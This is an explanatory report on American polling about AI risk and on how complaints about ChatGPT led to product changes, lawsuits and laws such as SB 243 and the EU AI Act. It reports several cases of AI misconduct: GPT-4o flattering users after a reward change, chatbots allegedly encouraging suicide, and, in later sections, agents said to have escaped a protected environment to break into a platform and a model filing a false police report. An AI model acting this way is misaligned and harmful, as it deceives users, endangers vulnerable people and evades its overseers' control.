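Extinction ranked near the bottom of the public's concerns about AI until September 2026, when warnings from people in the AI industry made headlines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result.

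These figures look like a huge jump from the 20% in Morning Consult's survey in May, but the questions were very different.

| Poll | Date | What people responded to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | November 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Morning Consult | May 2026 | A real risk that AI companies' products will end civilisation | 20% |
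| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

A comment under the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that the question in YouGov (2023) is ambiguous. "How concerned are you?" can mean how worried people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly answer "very concerned". This may explain why concern is much more common than the belief that extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's wording is also less extreme than YouGov's, since a system can potentially threaten survival without ending the human race.

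YouGov has asked the same question repeatedly, so its polling is the safest guide to how concern has changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Political loyalty, which has little to do with how a chatbot behaves, evidently affected who took up the warnings.

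Other opinions barely changed. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as Pew Research Center's 63% in February. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings seem to have drawn more attention to one risk without changing people's general judgement of AI.

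When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Both dangers are hard to see when using a chatbot, so people must have learned of them elsewhere, most likely from the news, films and AI companies' own warnings.

### When a question names the product

Pollsters don't always specify what they mean by "AI". Pew Research Center names ChatGPT when it asks about chatbot use, but refers only to "AI" when it asks about effects on society. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which regulations people prefer, similarly asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk "to human society". When a question gives no example, respondents have to think of their own, and for many it will be a chatbot.

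Morning Consult's data suggest that trust depends on which name people are asked about. In the United States, net trust was 18 for ChatGPT and 9 for OpenAI, the second figure calculated from the published shares. For AI in general, 63% of people said they trusted it only a little or not at all. That figure is only roughly comparable, because the brand questions let people say they had no opinion (44% did for OpenAI) and the question about AI apparently didn't. The gap between ChatGPT and OpenAI is easier to interpret, and it resembles the result of the hotel-booking interviews, in which people drew ChatGPT and left OpenAI out.

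If people are warmer towards ChatGPT than towards AI in general, a poll that gives ChatGPT as its example of AI should find less worry than one that gives no example. But an example could also increase worry about particular risks. A chatbot might remind people of pupils cheating or of unhealthy attachment, and facial recognition might remind them of the police.

Experiments suggest that the term itself affects answers. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to one of four terms, AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, and asked which applications used it. Most people who saw "AI" thought that virtual assistants such as Siri used it, but most didn't think Google Search did. Talking machines were already a typical example of AI in 2018. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020) collected words related to AI from 705 people and tested the words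 on 552 others. The choice of term changed how anxious people felt.

Neither experiment tested the name ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. A polling company could test its effect cheaply by asking a random half of its sample about "AI" and the other half about "AI, such as ChatGPT". Until somebody does, part of any difference between two polls may come from the example in the question.

### Worry, rules and the price of rules

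A poll can measure worry about AI, support for regulation in general, or support for a particular rule that has drawbacks, but news reports often treat these as one thing. Worry is common but often mild. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, more chose "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%).

More people support rules for AI in general than worry about AI. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI, and the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while 6% disagreed. Such questions are easy to agree with. On the off switch, respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement that included no counterargument and didn't specify how the switch would work or who would control it.

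Support for a measure depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The table compares four questions about halting development of powerful AI until it is shown to be safe or can be tested.

| Poll | Alternative on offer | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | None | Just under two thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down (47%) | 30% |
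| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, could therefore report strong support for a pause, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* could report in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Both probably reported the answers to their own questions accurately. The AI Policy Institute's two figures are the most informative because they come from one survey, so the date or the sample can't explain the 42-point difference. Most people who choose a ban over no rules would rather have rules than a ban.

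The wording of the alternatives can also be unfair. The AI Policy Institute says it matched each option with its strongest objection, but its "no regulation" option made users responsible for all illegal activity, which is not the strongest case for light regulation. Oversight still won majority support in all eight of its framings, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation.

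Some polls do mention a downside. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a better test, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right the first time even if that delayed breakthroughs. People want breakthroughs, particularly in medicine. Far fewer than 86% might accept downsides that affect them directly, such as a higher subscription price or having to prove their age before using ChatGPT.

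People also disagree about who should make the rules. In Pew Research Center's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Morning Consult found that Americans trusted the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies. These answers are compatible, since a person can distrust the government and still not want companies to regulate themselves. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but voters agreed little on who should regulate AI.

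Confidence in regulators also changes with the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Both groups were using the same chatbots during this period. Support for rules is much less partisan. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reported that slightly more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favoured regulating AI.

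Most of these requests have little to do with conversation. Large majorities in the polls support testing, standards and a slower pace, which suggests that picturing AI as a chatbot doesn't determine what people ask for. However, pollsters wrote the options, and many of those pollsters were interested in powerful AI. Pew asked an open question about what AI is, and a similar question about what protection people want would show what they ask for unprompted.

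### Broad but possibly shallow

Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, argues that public concern about AI is shallow. The Argument, a US magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

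These rounded figures imply that about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting extinction seems to make little difference to a voter's priorities. Perhaps many people who tick "likely" don't believe it the way they believe that rent will go up. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

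The alarm in September didn't turn AI into a leading election issue either. In late October, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

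But questions about top issues make people choose between problems, so somebody who cares a great deal about AI may still put the grocery bill and a sick parent first. Opinion can also harden quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain's own example is abortion. Before the constitutional right to abortion ended, polls showed that ending that right was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. And 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

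Support for rules is consistent across parties and framings, so it isn't just an artefact of one pollster's wording, but that doesn't show that people would give anything up for the rules or change their vote over them. A politician who ignores a demand that 86% of people support, but that few rank among their top concerns, risks little at the next election. They could also meet it without upsetting many voters, which may matter more when companies are lobbying against it.

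People may hold their demands about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, more firmly than their other demands about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed building new ones in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed it, and only 21% were in favour. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Residents can see the building and may worry about their electricity bills, while the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere. Even so, the AI Policy Institute found that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the other option was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety rules, although those rules would not reduce the size of the building.

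## How complaints about one product became product changes and laws

Besides telling pollsters that AI needs rules, people have campaigned against OpenAI and sued it over ChatGPT, which can take months or years. Some got what they wanted within days, while others are still in court. In Europe, politicians rewrote part of a law after the chatbot appeared.

### A flattering update and its withdrawal

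On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that after the update ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

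OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. In post-training, OpenAI scores each reply on several *reward signals*, such as whether it is correct and whether users like it, and trains the model to produce replies with high scores. In simplified form, a reply's total score is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

where *r* is the score on each signal and *w* is that signal's weight. Suppose an honest reply to a weak business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes that something similar happened. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes,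 this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. Users' complaints then helped to end a problem that users' approval had helped to cause. This could happen because people can enjoy each flattering reply and still object when they discover that ChatGPT flatters everyone. OpenAI's own monitoring of the update that weekend also contributed to the reversal.

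Besides rolling back the update, OpenAI responded to the complaints by promising to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to stop a release, and to add tests for sycophancy. Until then, the safety tests that could stop a release had dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had tracked faults such as invented facts but had not usually let them block a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised a choice of default personalities, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. These promises were voluntary, and outsiders could not enforce them. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compared the company's statements with its actions and pointed to areas that might need more oversight.

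### Users ask for GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so many people thought of its personality as ChatGPT's. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI withdrew eight older models at once, with no transition period. Users protested on Reddit, and on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

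Altman admitted that removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. In the same post, quoted in *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) on the technology blog Daring Fireball, he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. In the blog's view, users could reasonably expect notice but not permanent access to old models.

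Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, including 6% that did both. One user said losing it without notice hurt a creative business. Another compared the change to meeting a new person. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covered reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model.

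Lai also argues that the lack of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. But only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, and saying that a company forced a change on you is already close to talking about rights. All the posts came from 381 accounts, a tiny and unusually vocal part of ChatGPT's audience.

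In April users complained about too much flattery, and in August about too little warmth. These demands are compatible, because a friend can be warm and still say that a business plan is bad. The Model Spec calls for the same combination. Warmth and flattery are harder to separate in training, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the reply's kindness or its agreement. The two sets of complaints may have come largely from different people.

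GPT-4o's warmth had also done harm. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that in the week of the protest, the Wall Street Journal reported dozens of published ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then tried to satisfy both groups of users with an update that, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*, was meant to make the new model less distant without making it sycophantic.

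### Objections to a safety measure

In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen, because it wanted a more careful model to answer people in distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. To some users who had just won GPT-4o back, OpenAI seemed to be taking it away again during the conversations that mattered most to them.

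Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 21% opposed changes to how the model behaved, including safety measures and routing to other models. Only 1% asked for compensation or similar remedies.

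The demand percentages are provisional. Software based on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts. Wu has compared its results with those of other models and a human researcher for the reasons people gave, but not yet for their demands. The 6,270 accounts in the collection also posted about ten times each, so the percentages are shares of posts, not of people.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. Activity under the hashtag peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) said the August feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth. It also said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

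That figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. OpenAI had offered it only to paying users since August, while the 0.1% appears to be a share of all users. If that means the 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly that February, 0.1% would be about 900,000 people.

The August protest succeeded and the February one failed, although the February protest was larger by Wu's count. In August the change came without warning and affected everyone. By February OpenAI had given notice, given newer models some of GPT-4o's warmth, and moved nearly all its users to them. It was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's behaviour, which would have made keeping the model riskier, though its announcement did not mention them.

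The protest also makes it harder to argue that companies should simply listen to users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond sensitively to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Such attachment could explain some of the posts, but not those from people who had lost a tool they needed for work.

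### The Raine lawsuit and the regulators

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They allege that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. They blame the design of GPT-4o, including its memory and human-like manner, for making him dependent on it. They asked the court for damages and for an order requiring age checks and parental controls.

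OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In November 2025 its lawyers argued that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. But on the day the lawsuit was filed, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This weakness is easy to miss in tests that use short exchanges, and it affects the people who confide most in ChatGPT.

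On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to the account of a child aged 13 or over, set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, and turn off memory or voice. OpenAI may notify the parents if it detects signs of serious distress. Teenagers must agree to the link and can end it, but if they end it, the parent receives a message.

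On 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. By late January 2026 it had introduced age estimation in most markets. The system places people who seem to be under 18 in a more restricted version, and adults it misclassifies have to prove their age. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI also promised fewer preachy replies and a version for adults. Age checks let OpenAI respond to both complaints by restricting teenagers more and adults less.

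OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records related changes to the model and to the Model Spec:

- **3 October 2025:** an update to GPT-5, guided by mental health experts, to recognise distress and refer people to real-world help
- **27 October 2025:** guidance on delusions and mania, and a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant
- **18 December 2025:** principles for users aged 13 to 17, which ask the model to involve parents and other trusted adults when there are signs of danger
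- **18 August 2026:** clearer limits on how the model should relate to teenagers

The Raines had asked for age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI provided both. The timing suggests the lawsuit at least hurried the company. It probably wasn't the only cause, because OpenAI had already admitted GPT-4o's problems with dependency and its rivals were under similar pressure.

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and make money from chatbots that act as companions, and how they protect children. The companies were OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. The list suggests that ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the orders. In August Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic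 conversations with children. The FTC was gathering information for a study, so it didn't need to suspect any of the companies of breaking the law.

California's SB 243 even more clearly originated outside ChatGPT. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, seven months before the Raine lawsuit. The best-known case at the time was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, when the Raine case was also in the news.

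SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship over several conversations. Its definition mentions human-like features, so a product's persona affects whether the law applies. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because the exemptions cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service or work tasks.

Companies must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also publish and follow a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because the duties towards minors apply only when a company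 knows a user is a minor, a company that doesn't check ages has fewer duties. OpenAI's age estimates probably bring more of its users under the rules for minors.

| Measure | Start date | What it involves | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by families, beginning with the Raines | 26 August 2025 | Claims for damages and for changes to ChatGPT | 33 coordinated cases; liability undecided |
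| FTC inquiry | 11 September 2025 | Seven companies must answer questions about chatbots and children | A study, which creates no rules by itself |
| OpenAI's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Optional limits and alerts on linked accounts | Voluntary |
| SB 243 | Signed 13 October 2025 | Disclosure, crisis procedures and extra duties towards minors | In force since 1 January 2026; yearly reports due from July 2027 |
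| OpenAI's age estimates | January 2026 in most markets | Restricted version for users who seem to be under 18 | Voluntary |
| Lawsuits by nine states | June and October 2026 | Claims about safety promises, children's data and harm | Pending |

These changes did not end the complaints. On 11 June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy organisation, announced further cases, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Habib's father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). There are 33 coordinated cases, according to the San Francisco Focal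 (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and argue that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. If the states win, companies could be held liable when their assistants are less safe than they claimed.

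### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Europe's first action against ChatGPT came much earlier, on 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data at such a scale, told people too little about this use of their data and did not check whether users were children, and that ChatGPT made false statements about people.

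OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy information, a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data, and a question about age. It offered several of these protections to other Europeans too.

The formal case went on much longer. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the penalty in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, so the 2023 changes to ChatGPT mattered more than the fine. The Garante had also passed its file to Ireland's data protection authority, which took over as OpenAI's lead regulator in the EU once the company had set up an office there.

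### What ChatGPT changed in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring. It also required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, which is hard to classify by use because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants.

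The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had begun to fill this gap before ChatGPT existed. A Slovenian draft from November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems, and a French draft from 2022 set requirements for them. National diplomats agreed the Council's text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Under this text, general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, and a later measure would set out the details. Companies could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

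The European Parliament settled its position after ChatGPT had become famous. In February 2023 its two lead negotiators suggested classing systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The Parliament dropped that idea, but its position of 14 June 2023 covered *foundation models*, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, regardless of how they were used. Their developers would have to assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register the models. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have to label the output as AI-made, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The Parliament's announcement named ChatGPT as an example of such a system.

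The final law combines the two approaches. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers who break these rules.

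ChatGPT therefore did not prompt the EU to start considering general-purpose AI, but it most likely explains why the EU moved from regulating a model's uses to regulating the model itself, and why it paid attention to generated text and copyright. Image generators had also raised the copyright question. The threshold for systemic risk was influenced less by ChatGPT's conversational side, because it depends on computing power.

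### What these rules reach

Rules that respond to complaints about a chatbot tend to apply where people type to it. The table compares four of these measures on three kinds of problem.

| Measure | A teenager in distress confides in a chatbot | An agent breaks into a website | A developer uses a model only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls and age estimates | Yes, in ChatGPT | No | No |
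| SB 243 | Yes | No | No |
| Data protection law, as Italy applied it | Partly, through age checks | Only where personal data is involved | Partly, since it covers training on personal data |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Only if the risk counts as systemic | Partly, for the most powerful models | Mostly not |

Internal use is the largest gap. The EU's rules generally apply once a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. Its preamble also excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. These exclusions largely cover the weeks when AI companies use a new model only internally, but a model can already cause harm during testing. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment and broke into another company's online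 platform, and that OpenAI didn't discover this until days later.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243, doesn't have this gap. It requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to send summaries to the state. California therefore has one law for chatbots and another for the systems behind them. SB 53 followed a long debate about catastrophic risk, and its main provisions don't address complaints from people who use a chatbot.

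Lawsuits over chatbot harms are also starting to cover the risks of AI agents. The attorneys general mention agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents. Courts may still decide that these claims don't belong in a consumer case.

### Demands that came from insiders

Several of the most far-reaching demands of 2026 have little to do with using a chatbot. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Wu notes that signatories had to prove where they worked. One was an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who had dismissed GPT-4o the previous November as insufficiently aligned with human intentions and hoped it would soon be gone, though some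 users had wanted it back. The letter roon signed sought limits on much more powerful systems.

In September, the month of Jacob Coxon's warning, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the call. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those commitments are closer to what insiders had been asking for than to anything in the #keep4o posts. News in September of agents breaking into websites is another likely cause, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the warnings mattered.

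Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, ban systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise today's AI, which could include the chatbots people already use.

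Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November with Public Citizen and two other organisations, asks a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing frontier AI. The Raines had also relied on this Californian law, but their evidence was one teenager's conversations. The nonprofits instead begin with the July escape and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, then quote the companies' leaders at length. They cite Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

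Some of the quoted warnings are older than ChatGPT, so they can't be reactions to its persona. In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The plaintiffs would have had much of this evidence even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot. But they might not have had the same audience, because ChatGPT made the companies and their leaders famous.

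The two kinds of complaint also share some supporters. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, is one of the plaintiffs in a case about losing control of AI. Users may soon have complaints about agents too, because on 1 October 2026 OpenAI began introducing Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT.
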